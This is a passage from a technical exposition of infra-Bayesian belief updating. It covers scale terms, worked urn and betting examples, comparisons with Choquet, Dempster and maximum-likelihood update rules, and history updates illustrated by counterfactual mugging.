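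In the middle row, updating a crisp belief produces one that is not crisp. When yellow pays 1/2, the worst urn depends on the option. If the option pays less than 1/2 on black, Murphy fills the urn with black balls, and if it pays more, he fills it with yellow ones. Raising the payoff on black above 1/2 therefore adds no value. After the update, a bet on black is worth 1/2, and so is a ticket that pays half as much. No credal set can give both this value. In terms of a-measures, the urn without yellow balls becomes mass 1/2 on red and 1 on black with b = 0, and the urn without black balls becomes mass 1/2 on red with b = 1/2.

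After the update, the agent values a sure payoff of 1/2 at 3/4. Before the draw, a plan that pays 1/2 on every colour was worth 1/2. Among plans that pay 1/2 on yellow, the worst was worth 0 and the best was worth 2/3, so the sure 1/2 lies three quarters of the way from the worst to the best. Values after an update therefore show where an option lies between the worst and the best, and one can read them as expected payoffs only in special cases.

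### A bet that changes sides

The outside payoff can also decide which way the agent bets. Suppose a machine is either type A or type B, and the agent has no probabilities for the type. A lamp on the machine lights with probability 3/4 if the machine is type A and 1/4 if it is type B. The lamp lights, and the agent has half a dollar, any part of which it may bet at even odds on either type. If the lamp had stayed dark, the agent would have received c dollars without betting.

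The agent's money after the bet is a if the machine is type A and b if it is type B. The plan has an expected payoff of 3a/4 + c/4 under type A and b/4 + 3c/4 under type B, and the agent maximises the smaller of the two.

- With c = 0, it bets 25 cents on type B. It then has a = 1/4 and b = 3/4, and both expected payoffs are 3/16.
- With c = 1/2, it does not bet. Both expected payoffs are already 1/2, and a bet in either direction would lower one of them.
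- With c = 1, it bets 25 cents on type A. It then has a = 3/4 and b = 1/4, and both expected payoffs are 13/16.

With c = 0, the agent bets on type B even though the lit lamp is evidence for type A. Under type B the lamp usually stays dark and the agent gets nothing, so type B is where it most needs money when the lamp lights. With c = 1, the agent gets a dollar if the lamp stays dark. It misses that dollar more often under type A, so type A is now the poorer case.

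The updated belief for c = 0 consists of mass 3 on type A and mass 1 on type B. Kosoy has used a belief of exactly this form to show that an infra-Bayesian agent may want to stake only part of its money. For a credal set this never helps, because the worst-case value of a single bet rises or falls in a straight line with the stake, so the best stake is either everything or nothing. (When the line is flat, every stake is equally good.)

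### Outside payoffs that vary

A constant g already gives every value from the lower to the upper probability. A g that varies from outcome to outcome cannot go beyond them. Let R be a member of the credal set for which the best-case function 1★g has its lowest expected payoff, and let Q be one for which the worst-case function 0★g has its lowest. Under any single member P, the two functions differ by exactly P(L). Therefore

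- E(1★g) equals R(0★g) + R(L), which is at least E(0★g) + R(L);
- E(1★g) is at most Q(1★g), which equals E(0★g) + Q(L).

The scale term thus lies between R(L) and Q(L). Since the credal set is convex, it contains a mixture of R and Q that gives the event a probability equal to the scale term. Every scale term of a crisp belief is therefore the probability of the event under some member of the credal set, but the member may change with g and with the event.

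A higher payoff outside the event never lowers the scale term when g is constant, but it can when g varies. Suppose there are three outcomes x, y and z, and a belief made up of two distributions and their mixtures. The first distribution gives x and y probability 1/2 each, and the second makes z certain. Let z pay 1/2 and y pay 0. For the event {x}, the scale term is the lowest expected payoff when x pays 1, minus the lowest when x pays 0. If x pays 1, the expected payoff is 1/2 under both distributions. If x pays 0, it is 0 under the first and 1/2 under the second, so the scale term is 1/2 - 0 = 1/2. Now suppose y pays 1 instead. If x pays 1, the expected payoff is 1 under the first distribution and 1/2 under the second, so the lowest is still 1/2. If x pays 0, it is 1/2 under both. The scale term falls to 0 because the second distribution gives an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever x pays.

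In a working agent, g is seldom constant. Aryal and colleagues set it equal to the agent's return function, which assigns a payoff to every complete history, so each ruled-out history counts for the payoff it would have given. This takes little computation because the raw update maps straight lines to straight lines and so creates no new corners in the set of a-measures. Their program needs to store only the corners that can give a worst case. For the urn, these are the compositions with t = 0 and t = 2/3, so the scale term for any g is the smaller of two numbers minus the smaller of two others.

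### Sums below and above 1

If scale terms were probabilities, the terms for red, black and yellow would add up to 1. The interpolation formula gives these values for a constant outside payoff:

| Event | c = 0 | c = 1/2 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| yellow | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Sum of the three | 1/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

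The columns for c = 0 and c = 1 are the urn's lower and upper probabilities, so under the same belief, the values for disjoint events can sum to less than the value for their union when c = 0 and to more when c = 1.

The failure is easiest to measure for an event and its complement. If w is the gap between the upper and lower probability of the event, the two scale terms sum to

1 + (2c − 1) · w.

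The sum is below 1 when c is less than 1/2 and above 1 when c is more than 1/2. In both cases, its difference from 1 grows with the ambiguity. For black, w is 2/3, so the terms for "black" and "not black" sum to 1/3 when c = 0 and to 5/3 when c = 1.

At c = 1/2, the numbers for an event and its complement always sum to 1. In the urn, the numbers for the six events also equal the probabilities they would have if the urn held 30 balls of each colour. This additivity comes from the urn's symmetry, and an outside payoff of 1/2 does not guarantee it in general. The urn's credal set is a line segment with the equal mix at its midpoint. Each composition in the set has a counterpart at the same distance on the other side of the midpoint, so the average of an event's lower and upper probability is its probability under the equal mix. The same holds for any credal set that is symmetric about a central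 distribution in this way.

Total ignorance over three outcomes is not symmetric in this sense. Its credal set contains every distribution and forms a triangle. Each outcome has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1, so with c = 1/2 each has a scale term of 1/2, and the three sum to 3/2. The sum can also be less than 1. Suppose the agent knows that one of the three outcomes is impossible and the other two are equally likely, but has no probabilities over which one is impossible. Each outcome then has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1/2, so with c = 1/2 each has a scale term of 1/4, and the three sum to 3/4.

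An agent's updated values can differ from a Bayesian's even when all its scale terms match the Bayesian's distribution. After learning "not yellow", a Bayesian who believes in the equal mix values a ticket that pays 1/2 on black at 1/4. The agent with the ambiguous urn and c = 1/2 has the same scale terms for all six events but values the ticket at 1/2.

### Types of infradistribution

This behaviour depends on how E changes when all payoffs change together. Kosoy and Appel distinguish several types of infradistribution by this change in E. Each type also corresponds to a condition on the a-measures (m, b) needed to describe the belief.

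| Type | How E responds | Condition on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| homogeneous | multiplying every payoff by a number multiplies the value by it | b = 0 |
| cohomogeneous | moving every payoff some fraction of the way to 1 moves the value the same fraction of the way | total mass + b = 1 |
| c-additive | adding a constant to every payoff adds it to the value | total mass = 1 |
| crisp | all of the above | total mass = 1 and b = 0 |

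These conditions apply as long as the payoffs stay between 0 and 1. (The "c" in "c-additive" stands for "constant".) You can check from the last column that a belief satisfying any two of the first three conditions is crisp.

Crispness makes the interpolation formula work, and each half of the formula needs a different part of crispness. The best-case function comes from a bet on L by moving every payoff a fraction c of the way to 1, and cohomogeneity is enough to give it the value c + (1 − c)·E(L). The worst-case function comes from a bet against L by multiplying every payoff by c, and homogeneity is enough to multiply the bet's value by c too. Unless both properties hold, g = 0 still gives E(L) and g = 1 still gives 1 minus the value of a bet against L, but the values in between need not lie on a straight line.

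An update with g = 0 preserves homogeneity, since no outside payoff enters b. This is why the urn with nothing on yellow gave masses from 1 to 3 and no guaranteed payoff. An update with g = 1 preserves cohomogeneity, because the mass that a distribution loses outside L is added to b as guaranteed payoff. In the urn with 1 on yellow, the composition t keeps a mass of 1/3 + t and receives b = 2/3 − t, which sum to 1. For an agent that does not care what happens outside the event, Kosoy and Appel consider g = 1 more sensible than the more obvious g = 0, because under g = 1 the distributions that gave the event a high probability tend to determine the values.

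The coin example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS produced a belief that is c-additive but not crisp, because both pairs ended with mass 1 and one still had b = 1/2. Under this belief, a sure payoff of 1/2 is worth 1/2. The urn with 1/2 on yellow gives a belief of none of these types. One of its pairs has mass 3/2 and a guaranteed payoff of 0, and the other has mass 1/2 and a guaranteed payoff of 1/2, so a sure 1/2 is worth 3/4.

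### When g = 0 gives sums above 1

For a credal set, the scale terms of exclusive events never sum to more than 1 when g = 0, because every member's probabilities for these events sum to at most 1 and the lower probabilities are no larger. But a belief that is not crisp can give a sum above 1 when g = 0 and a sum below 1 when g = 1.

Suppose a game may or may not take place, and the agent has no probabilities for whether it will. If there is no game, the agent gets 1/2. If there is one, someone tosses a fair coin, and f gives the agent's payoffs on heads and tails. Write μ(f) for the average of these two payoffs. Before the agent knows whether there will be a game, the plan is worth the smaller of μ(f) and 1/2. Now it learns that the game will take place. With g = 1/2, the best case is worth 1/2 and the worst case 0, so the scale term is 1/2 and the updated belief is

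E(f) = the smaller of 2μ(f) and 1.

With this belief, a bet on heads is worth 1, since μ gives heads probability 1/2, and a bet on tails is also worth 1. With g = 0, heads and tails therefore each have a scale term of 1. These sum to 2, but the agent does not believe that both sides will come up. Before it knew about the game, a bet on either side was enough to raise its worst-case expected payoff to 1/2, the amount it would get without a game, and a bet on both sides could not raise it further. The update rescales that 1/2 to 1, so a bet on both sides is still worth no more than a bet on one.

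The excess comes from the way this belief values sure payoffs. Take n exclusive events that cover all the possibilities. The average of the n bets on them pays 1/n whatever happens. E is concave, so this average is worth at least the average of the bets' values, and therefore

sum of the scale terms with g = 0 ≤ n · E(1/n).

If a sure payoff of 1/n is worth 1/n, the sum is at most 1. Homogeneity, cohomogeneity and c-additivity each guarantee this condition. Under the same condition, a similar argument with bets against the events shows that the terms for g = 1 sum to at least 1. In the game, a sure payoff of 1/2 is worth 1, so the upper bound for two events is 2, which heads and tails reach.

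With g = 1, the same belief gives both heads and tails a scale term of 0. If tails pays 1, μ(f) is at least 1/2 whatever heads pays, so the plan already has the highest possible value. The payoff on heads then makes no difference to that value, so the agent cannot update on heads, even though the coin is fair.

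## Similar quantities in other theories of imprecise belief

Economists faced the problem of missing payoffs long before Kosoy and Appel did. Under the "sure-thing principle", named by the statistician Leonard Savage, the ranking of two options does not depend on payoffs they share outside an event. The maxmin agent violates this principle with the urn. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) proposed a family of update rules for agents that violate it, and the divisor in those rules is a scale term.

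### Completing options with a fixed act

An act specifies a payoff for every outcome. To compare two acts after the event L occurs, Gilboa and Schmeidler choose a third act h in advance, replace both acts' payoffs outside L with those of h, and apply the agent's original preferences to the results. Pires explains in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002) that every h gives the same ranking when the sure-thing principle holds, but that otherwise the ranking depends on h. In the notation of the infra-Bayesian update, h is the outside payoff g, and replacing the payoffs of an act f outside L with those of g gives f★g.

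Gilboa and Schmeidler work with Choquet expected utility, a theory in which a capacity v represents the agent's belief. If a payoff function f has values between 0 and 1, its Choquet value is the average, as t runs from 0 to 1, of the capacity of the event that f is at least t. If v is additive, this is the ordinary expected payoff.

A capacity is convex if v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) is always at least v(A) + v(B), where A ∪ B means that at least one of the events happens and A ∩ B that both do. *When is Ambiguity-Attitude Constant?* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2012) restates Schmeidler's theorem that, for such capacities, the Choquet value equals the worst-case expected payoff over the core, the set of distributions that give every event at least its capacity. The lower probabilities of the three-colour urn are convex and their core is the urn's credal set, so both theories describe an agent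 facing that urn.

Now let h pay 1 on some part D of the outcomes outside L, and 0 on the rest. After L, a bet on B becomes an act that pays 1 on (B ∩ L) ∪ D and is worth the capacity of that event. A bet that cannot win is worth v(D), and a bet that cannot lose is worth v(L ∪ D). Rescaling these two values to 0 and 1 gives the updated capacity:

v_L(B) = [v((B ∩ L) ∪ D) − v(D)] / [v(L ∪ D) − v(D)].

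The divisor is E(1★h) − E(0★h), the scale term of L when the outside payoff takes only the values 0 and 1. For the event "black" in the urn, the divisor is 2/3 if D contains yellow and 0 otherwise. Adding red to D does not change the divisor, because the number of red balls is known.

Outside payoffs between 0 and 1 lead to an average of such divisors. Let D_t be the set of outcomes outside L on which g pays at least t. For t above 0, the function 1★g pays at least t exactly on L ∪ D_t, and 0★g does so exactly on D_t. For an agent that uses Choquet values, therefore,

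P^g(L) = the average of v(L ∪ D_t) − v(D_t) as t runs from 0 to 1.

If yellow would have paid 0.3, then D_t contains yellow for three tenths of the thresholds, and the scale term of "black" is 0.3 · 2/3 = 0.2.

This formula can fail for the many credal sets that do not yield Choquet values, including the one for the earlier urn with equal numbers of red and black balls. Suppose that yellow pays 1/2 and black pays nothing. A ticket that also pays 1 on red has an expected payoff of 1/2 under every composition, while without that prize the ticket is worth 0 in the worst case, so the scale term of "red" is 1/2. The formula instead gives 3/8, because the lower probabilities do not reflect that red and black are equally frequent.

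### Worst and best outcomes outside the event

If h pays the worst outcome everywhere outside L, D is empty and the divisor is v(L). The updated capacity is then v(B ∩ L) / v(L), which looks just like Bayes' rule. If h pays the best outcome everywhere outside L, the divisor is 1 − v(not L), and

v_L(B) = [v((B ∩ L) ∪ not L) − v(not L)] / [1 − v(not L)].

This is Dempster's rule, which the statistician Arthur Dempster proposed in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer made central to his theory of belief functions.

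A belief function assigns mass to sets of outcomes, and an event's capacity is the total mass of the sets wholly inside it. In the urn, {red} has mass 1/3 and {black, yellow} has mass 2/3, because nothing is known about how the 60 balls divide between black and yellow. When someone reports "not yellow", Dempster's rule removes yellow from every set, so the mass of 2/3 moves to {black}. It then divides by the total mass of the sets that still contain an outcome, which is 1 here, so black gets 2/3 and red gets 1/3. Under the rule with divisor v(L), only sets wholly inside L, here {red, black}, keep their mass. The only such set with mass is {red}, and dividing its 1/3 by v(L), which is also 1/3, makes red certain.

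Eichberger and colleagues call the rule with divisor v(L) the optimistic update, because the agent assumes that it would have received the worst outcome if L had not occurred. Gilboa and Schmeidler thought Dempster's rule suited an agent that dislikes ambiguity better. In Pires's account of their argument, such an agent assumes that it has just missed the best prize, so it is disappointed that L occurred. The names refer to these assumptions, and neither rule always gives the higher value. After "not yellow", the optimistic update gives the higher value to a bet on red, and Dempster's rule gives the higher value to a bet on black.

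### Maximum likelihood

Gilboa and Schmeidler define maximum-likelihood updating for an agent with a credal set. The agent keeps only the members of the set that give L its highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. In the urn, "not yellow" is most likely when there are no yellow balls, so the agent keeps the composition with 30 red and 60 black balls. Red again gets probability 1/3 and black 2/3.

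Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the two approaches agree for agents that both theories can describe. When every outcome outside L pays 1, Murphy makes L as likely as he can. If the credal set is the core of a convex capacity, he can do this and still distribute the probability within L as badly as possible for the agent. Some member with the highest probability of L is therefore always a worst case, and the agent can ignore the members that made L less likely. Gilboa and Schmeidler offer their result as a kind of foundation for classical statistics, because it often fits a model by choosing the parameters that make the data most likely.

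*Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (2021) gives the same condition for the agreement: its account of the rules requires the set of priors to be the core of a convex capacity. For other credal sets, completion with the best payoff and maximum likelihood can come apart. Take the earlier machine, whose lamp lights with probability 3/4 if it is type A and 1/4 if it is type B. When the lamp lights, maximum likelihood discards type B altogether. Updating with g = 1 divides by the upper probability of the light, 3/4, and gives

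updated value of f = the smaller of f(A) and f(B)/3 + 2/3.

Type B keeps a third of its mass and receives a guaranteed payoff of 2/3. So the infra-Bayesian agent values a ticket that pays 1 if the machine is type A and nothing otherwise at 2/3, and it prefers a sure payoff of 0.8. An agent that uses maximum likelihood is certain of type A and prefers the ticket. It would also bet its whole half dollar on type A, while the infra-Bayesian agent with an outside payoff of 1 bet only 25 cents.

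### Why only the extreme payoffs keep Choquet values

Completing an act f with payoffs of 0 and 1 always produces another Choquet value. For each t, the completed act pays at least t on D and on the part of L where f pays at least t. After the subtraction and division, averaging over t therefore gives the Choquet value of f for the capacity v_L.

No other completion works in general. Horie (2007), in *A General Update Rule for Convex Capacities*, reports Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem that the completing act must pay the best outcome on some fixed event and the worst outcome everywhere else. Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, likewise says that the unrealised event must yield the highest or the lowest possible payoff for the updated preferences to remain within Choquet expected utility. The exception is an additive capacity, for which every completion gives Bayes' rule.

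The urn example shows that Choquet expected utility can fail to represent the updated preferences when the payoff is intermediate. When yellow pays 1/2, a bet on black is worth the same after the update as a ticket that pays half as much on black, and both are better than no ticket. In Choquet expected utility, the value of a ticket that pays only on black is the utility of the payoff times the capacity of black. The two tickets can therefore tie only if that capacity is 0, in which case both would also tie with no ticket.

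Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem therefore limits the choice of h. Kosoy and Appel allow every g between 0 and 1 and accept a larger class of preferences instead. Their g is the payoff that the agent would actually have received outside L. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rules each fix h regardless of what the agent stood to gain outside L, so the updated preferences depend only on payoffs inside L, a property called consequentialism.

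Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, demonstrate the difference on Ellsberg's bets. Once the ball is known not to be yellow, Dempster's rule makes black a better bet than red. This fits the earlier preference for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", but reverses the preference for red over black. The optimistic update assumes that yellow pays nothing, so it keeps the preference for red over black and reverses the other. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps both preferences because it uses g = 1 for bets that include yellow and g = 0 for those that do not. In an experiment by Dominiak and colleagues (2012), which Asano and Kojima cite, significantly more people gave up their earlier plans than let payoffs outside the event affect their choice. A fixed h may therefore describe human behaviour better.

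### Decision weights

Another way to write the Choquet value is to list the outcomes from the highest payoff to the lowest and give each a weight. The weight of an outcome x is

v(D ∪ {x}) − v(D),

where D now contains the outcomes listed before x. Eichberger and colleagues define Choquet expected utility by this sum of payoffs times weights. The decision weight has the same form as Gilboa and Schmeidler's divisor, with the outcomes that pay more than x in place of those on which h pays 1.

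For any one option, the weights add to 1 because they are differences between successive capacities. They are non-additive in the sense that an outcome's weight can change from one option to another. Suppose a ticket on the urn pays 1 on red, 1/2 on black and y on yellow. If y is below 1/2, black comes second in the list and its weight is v(red or black) − v(red) = 0. If y is above 1/2, black comes last and its weight is 1 − v(red or yellow) = 2/3.

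Payoffs therefore affect decision weights only through their order. Black's weight jumps from 0 to 2/3 as y passes 1/2, while its scale term, 2y/3, rises steadily with y. Black's own payoff also affects its weight, by fixing black's place in the list, but does not affect its scale term. Unlike the weights, scale terms need not add up to 1.

A mixture of lower and upper probabilities also has a place in this theory. Eichberger and colleagues study capacities of the form

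α · v(A) + (1 − α) · [1 − v(not A)],

with v convex and α between 0 and 1. For the urn, these are the scale terms for a constant outside payoff of 1 − α. But Eichberger and colleagues interpret α as a degree of pessimism, since it makes the Choquet value a mixture of the worst and the best expected payoff, with weight α on the worst. With α = 1/2, a bet on black is worth 1/3 before the draw. An infra-Bayesian agent still values that bet at 0, even if it would later use 1/2 as its outside payoff. The outside payoff does not soften the agent's pessimism.

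### A separate divisor for each distribution

A credal set can be updated on L by applying Bayes' rule to each member P. The value of f is then the lowest P(L·f) / P(L) over all members. Economists usually call this full Bayesian updating. Wang calls it the generalised Bayes rule and lists Peter Walley among the statisticians who studied it. Each divisor P(L) is an ordinary probability and does not involve payoffs. The resulting lower probabilities are non-additive because different events can have their lowest probabilities under different members.

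Pires derives the rule from conditions on preferences. Her central condition is that if f is as good as a sure payoff y once L has happened, then before L, an act that pays f inside L and y outside it must be as good as a sure y. In infra-Bayesian notation, y solves

E(f★y) = y.

To see why, let y be the lowest value of P(L·f) / P(L). The glued function f★y has expected payoff P(L·f) + (1 − P(L))·y, which is at least y for every member and exactly y for the member that attains the minimum. The lowest expected payoff of f★y is therefore y, so full Bayesian updating also completes options outside L, but with each option's own updated value. For a bet on red after "not yellow", setting the lowest expected payoff equal to y gives y = 1/3, because black pays nothing. For a bet on black, it gives y = 2y/3, so y = 0, and no single g produces both values.

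When the belief is a convex capacity, Horie gives the updated capacity of B as

v(B ∩ L) / [v(B ∩ L) + 1 − v(B ∪ not L)].

Here the divisor depends on B as well as L. It is the probability of L under a member that is as unfavourable to B as possible, since it adds the lowest probability of "B and L" to the highest probability of "L without B". The three rules give these results for the urn after "not yellow":

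| Rule | Divisor for red | Divisor for black | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst payoff outside | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Best payoff outside (Dempster) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Bayes' rule for each member | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If we update each member by Bayes' rule, the worst urn for a bet on red contains 60 black balls, so "not yellow" is certain. The worst urn for a bet on black contains no black balls, so "not yellow" has probability 1/3. Horie combines all three rules in one formula, which divides the outcomes outside L into three groups. The first group pays the worst outcome, the second pays the best outcome, and the third pays the value of the bet itself. If the third group is empty, her formula reduces to Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

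The resulting capacity can contain less information than the updated set because, as Horie notes, its core may include distributions that do not come from updating any prior. Full Bayesian updating of a core can produce a set that is not the core of any convex capacity, so this rule too can take an agent outside Choquet expected utility.

Pires argues that a cautious agent should keep every distribution that might still be true. She acknowledges the objection that this includes distributions under which the observation was very unlikely. Distributions that gave the observation probability 0 have no posterior, and Pires leaves them out of the updated set. The rule therefore works even for the report "the ball is black", for which the scale term with g = 0 is 0. The composition without black balls is excluded, and every other composition gives black probability 1 after the update.

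### Dividing by the largest possibility

Possibility theory gives each outcome x a degree of possibility π(x) between 0 and 1, and at least one outcome must have degree 1. The possibility of an event, Π(L), is the largest degree of any outcome in it (or the supremum, the least upper bound, if there is no largest). The possibility of "A or B" is therefore the larger of the two possibilities and not their sum. To update on L, one common rule removes the outcomes outside L and divides the rest by Π(L):

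π(x given L) = π(x) / Π(L).

Suppose a key has possibility 1 of being in a drawer, 1/2 of being on a desk and 1/4 of being in a car. If it is not in the drawer, dividing the other two degrees by 1/2 brings the highest back to 1, which gives the desk possibility 1 and the car possibility 1/2. The sum of the degrees has no significance.

This rule doesn't use payoffs, but its divisor, Π(L), equals the scale term for the outside payoff g = 1. That scale term is the upper probability of L, taken here over the credal set of all distributions that give no event more probability than its possibility. The upper probability is Π(L) because a distribution in this set can put probability Π(L) on the most possible outcome in L and the rest on an outcome with possibility 1. In the key example, "not in the drawer" has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1/2, so a constant outside payoff c would give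 it a scale term of c/2, while possibility theory divides by 1/2 whatever c is.

The same holds when the observation is a likelihood. Suppose both types of the machine have possibility 1. Once the lamp lights, multiplying by the likelihoods gives 3/4 for type A and 1/4 for type B, and dividing both by the larger number gives 1 and 1/3. These are also the masses the two types received in the infra-Bayesian update with g = 1. The guaranteed payoff of 2/3 for type B is 1 minus type B's possibility.

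### Semimeasures and missing probability

A semimeasure over sequences of bits assigns each finite sequence x a number ν(x) such that

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1),

where x0 and x1 are x followed by another 0 or 1. The empty sequence gets at most 1. An ordinary probability distribution would have equality. Semimeasures arise when the sequence is the output of a randomly chosen program, because a program may print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. The probability of the next bit after x is ν(x0)/ν(x) or ν(x1)/ν(x), and the two may add up to less than 1.

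One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) instead interprets it as ignorance about how the sequence continues, which makes a semimeasure a belief function. For example, suppose ν is 1 for the empty sequence, 1/2 for 0 and 1/4 for 1. The remaining 1/4 is then a mass on the set of all sequences, just as the urn has a mass of 2/3 on {black, yellow}. The first bit is 0 with lower probability 1/2 and upper probability 3/4.

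The divisor ν(x) is then a lower probability, which is the scale term with g = 0. A different outside payoff changes both the divisor and what happens to the missing mass. Suppose ν is 1/4 for both 00 and 01, and the first bit is 0. Dividing by ν(0) = 1/2 gives each value of the next bit probability 1/2, so the earlier ignorance disappears. With an outside payoff of 1, the divisor is 3/4, so each value gets 1/3 and the remaining 1/3 is ignorance about the next bit.

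The semimeasure's divisor does not depend on payoffs, but valuing a policy requires assigning a payoff to the missing mass. If the missing mass represents the end of the sequence, its payoff is that of a sequence that stops there. If it represents ignorance, a pessimistic agent assigns it the payoff of the worst continuation. The two interpretations give every policy the same value when payoffs are sums of non-negative rewards and the worst continuation adds no reward.

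## The scale term of a history

An agent that acts over time updates on a history, the sequence of its actions and observations so far. Its choices help determine which histories can occur, so its beliefs about histories must depend on its policy. In a policy-dependent environment, such as one with a predictor, the payoffs outside a history can also depend on what the agent would do after it. The scale term of a history can then exceed the probability of that history under every policy. This never happens when an agent with a credal set updates on an event.

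### Hypotheses

Kosoy and Appel represent the agent's beliefs by a hypothesis, which maps each policy π to a set of a-measures over the histories that π can produce. (They also call it a belief function, but it is unrelated to Dempster–Shafer belief functions.) Each set has its own worst-case expectation, written E_π. If the agent knows exactly how likely each policy makes each history, one probability distribution per policy is enough. If it faces one of several environments and has no probabilities for them, the set for π contains the distribution that π produces in each environment and the mixtures of these distributions.

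A hypothesis can describe a predictor because two policies that act alike for a long time may still have very different distributions. But Kosoy and Appel require that a change of policy in the very distant future changes the set only slightly. In a repeated game, a predictor may base today's reward on what the agent would do in the next 100 rounds, but not on whether it would behave well in every round forever. This continuity condition guarantees that a best policy exists. It rules out, for example, a predictor that pays 1 − 1/n at the start to an agent that would stop working in round n, and nothing to an agent that would never stop. With that predictor, stopping later always pays more but never stopping pays nothing, so no policy is best.

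A partial policy specifies the agent's actions in some situations and leaves the rest open. Its set pools the a-measures of all the complete policies that extend it, with histories cut short where the partial policy stops specifying actions. Murphy can choose from the whole pool, so the worst-case value of a partial policy is the lowest value among the complete policies that extend it. Updating on a history h uses the off-history policy σ, a partial policy that specifies what the agent does everywhere except after h and whose actions are compatible with reaching h.

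### One normalisation for all policies

An infradistribution has only one worst-case expectation to normalise. A hypothesis has one for each policy, and Kosoy and Appel normalise them collectively:

- the lowest E_π(0) over all policies is 0;
- the highest E_π(1) over all policies is 1.

A single policy may therefore have E_π(0) = 1/3, or E_π(1) = 2/3. Normalising each policy separately would remove such differences, but the agent needs them to compare policies. If it subtracted different numbers from the values of paying a debt and refusing to pay, it could no longer tell from the results which was better.

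The scale term of a history follows the same pattern. Let 1★g and 0★g be the same glued functions as before, with "the complete history begins with h" as the event. Then

P^g(h) = [the highest E_π(1★g) over the policies π that extend σ] − E_σ(0★g).

The value also depends on σ and on the hypothesis, which this notation omits. In most applications, g is the agent's payoff function.

The second term is the worst case. Since σ is a partial policy, E_σ(0★g) is already the lowest value of 0★g among the complete policies that extend σ. The best case takes the maximum value of 1★g over continuations after h, because E_σ(1★g) assumes the least favourable one. The continuation matters even though both functions are constant after h, because a predictor can respond to it by changing the payoffs elsewhere or the chance of reaching h. If E_σ(1★g) were used instead, a payoff of 1 after h would have an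 updated value above 1 under a better continuation. In an ordinary environment the maximum makes no difference, because nothing outside h depends on what the agent would do after h.

Kosoy and Appel warn that the scale terms of histories are also not additive, and suggest thinking of each as the factor needed to renormalise after an update rather than as a true probability. But in several of their results, the scale term appears where the Bayesian version has a probability.

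The update itself works as it does for events, with one extra step. To judge a policy for the time after h, the agent glues it to σ, which gives a complete policy π, and looks up the set for π. Each a-measure in that set then changes by the rule

(m, b) becomes (m_h, b + m(0★g) − E_σ(0★g)) / P^g(h),

where m_h is the part of m on histories that begin with h. The update also removes h from the front of these histories, so that they start from the agent's present position. Every policy gets the same subtraction and the same division.

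*Proofs Section 2 3 Updates Decision Theory* checks that these are the right constants. Before the subtraction and the division, a policy π has the value E_π(1★g) for a constant payoff of 1 and E_π(0★g) for a constant payoff of 0. Collective normalisation requires the highest value for payoff 1 and the lowest value for payoff 0, which are the two terms of the definition. Most of the proof addresses the harder task of showing that the updated map is still a hypothesis, provided that the scale term is not 0. Payoffs between 0 and 1 are convenient in one step because the update then adds to b at most the mass it removes outside h, so the total of mass and b cannot grow before the division.

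The off-history policy matters even without a predictor. Suppose the agent can pick up a dollar if the lamp stays dark on the earlier machine, which lights its lamp with probability 3/4 or 1/4 depending on its type. A history with the dollar pays 1 and a dark history without it pays 0. If the agent planned to pick up the dollar, the outside payoff is 1 and the history "lit" has a scale term of 3/4. If it planned to leave the dollar, the outside payoff is 0 and the scale term is 1/4. The belief, payoff function and history are the same in both cases, which differ only in what the agent planned to do if the lamp stayed dark.

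### Counterfactual mugging

In the thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands tails, the predictor rewards the agent, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the payoffs are as follows:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| agent that pays when asked | 0.4 | 1 |
| agent that refuses when asked | 0.5 | 0.5 |

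The agent knows all this, so each policy has a single probability distribution and Murphy has nothing to choose. In advance, paying is worth (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 and refusing is worth (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

The coin lands heads and the predictor asks for the money. The history h is "heads, asked". The agent has no other decision to make, so σ only leaves open whether it pays. For the best case, replace the payoff on heads by 1. A payer then expects 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, a refuser expects 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, and the maximum is 1. For the worst case, replace the payoff on heads by 0. A payer expects 0.5, a refuser expects 0.25, and the minimum is 0.25. The scale term is

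P^g(h) = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75,

although heads has probability 0.5 under both policies.

The updated a-measure for paying has mass 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 and a guaranteed payoff of (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3. The one for refusing has mass 2/3 and no guaranteed payoff. Paying is therefore worth (2/3)(0.4) + 1/3 = 0.6, and refusing is worth (2/3)(0.5) = 1/3. To recover the values in advance, multiply by the scale term and add back the worst case:

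- paying: 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.6 = 0.7;
- refusing: 0.25 + 0.75 · 1/3 = 0.5.

The agent pays after seeing heads, as it would have planned to. The two rankings always agree in this way, by Kosoy and Appel's dynamic consistency theorem.

Normalising each policy separately makes the agent refuse instead. For a payer, the values on heads run from 0.5 to 1, so paying scores (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4. For a refuser, they run from 0.25 to 0.75, so refusing scores (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5. These scores are just the payoffs on heads. The error comes from subtracting 0.5 from the payer's value but only 0.25 from the refuser's, which removes the payer's advantage on tails. The divisors do not cause the error, since both equal 0.5, the true probability of heads.

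An agent following evidential decision theory, which values an act by the expected payoff given that the agent performs it, also refuses here if it takes into account that the coin landed heads. A reader commenting on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation Realizability and Decision* asked whether infra-Bayesianism ever differs from that theory in what it does. The reply was that the two do agree in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one. They differ, for example, in counterfactual mugging, according to the same reply.

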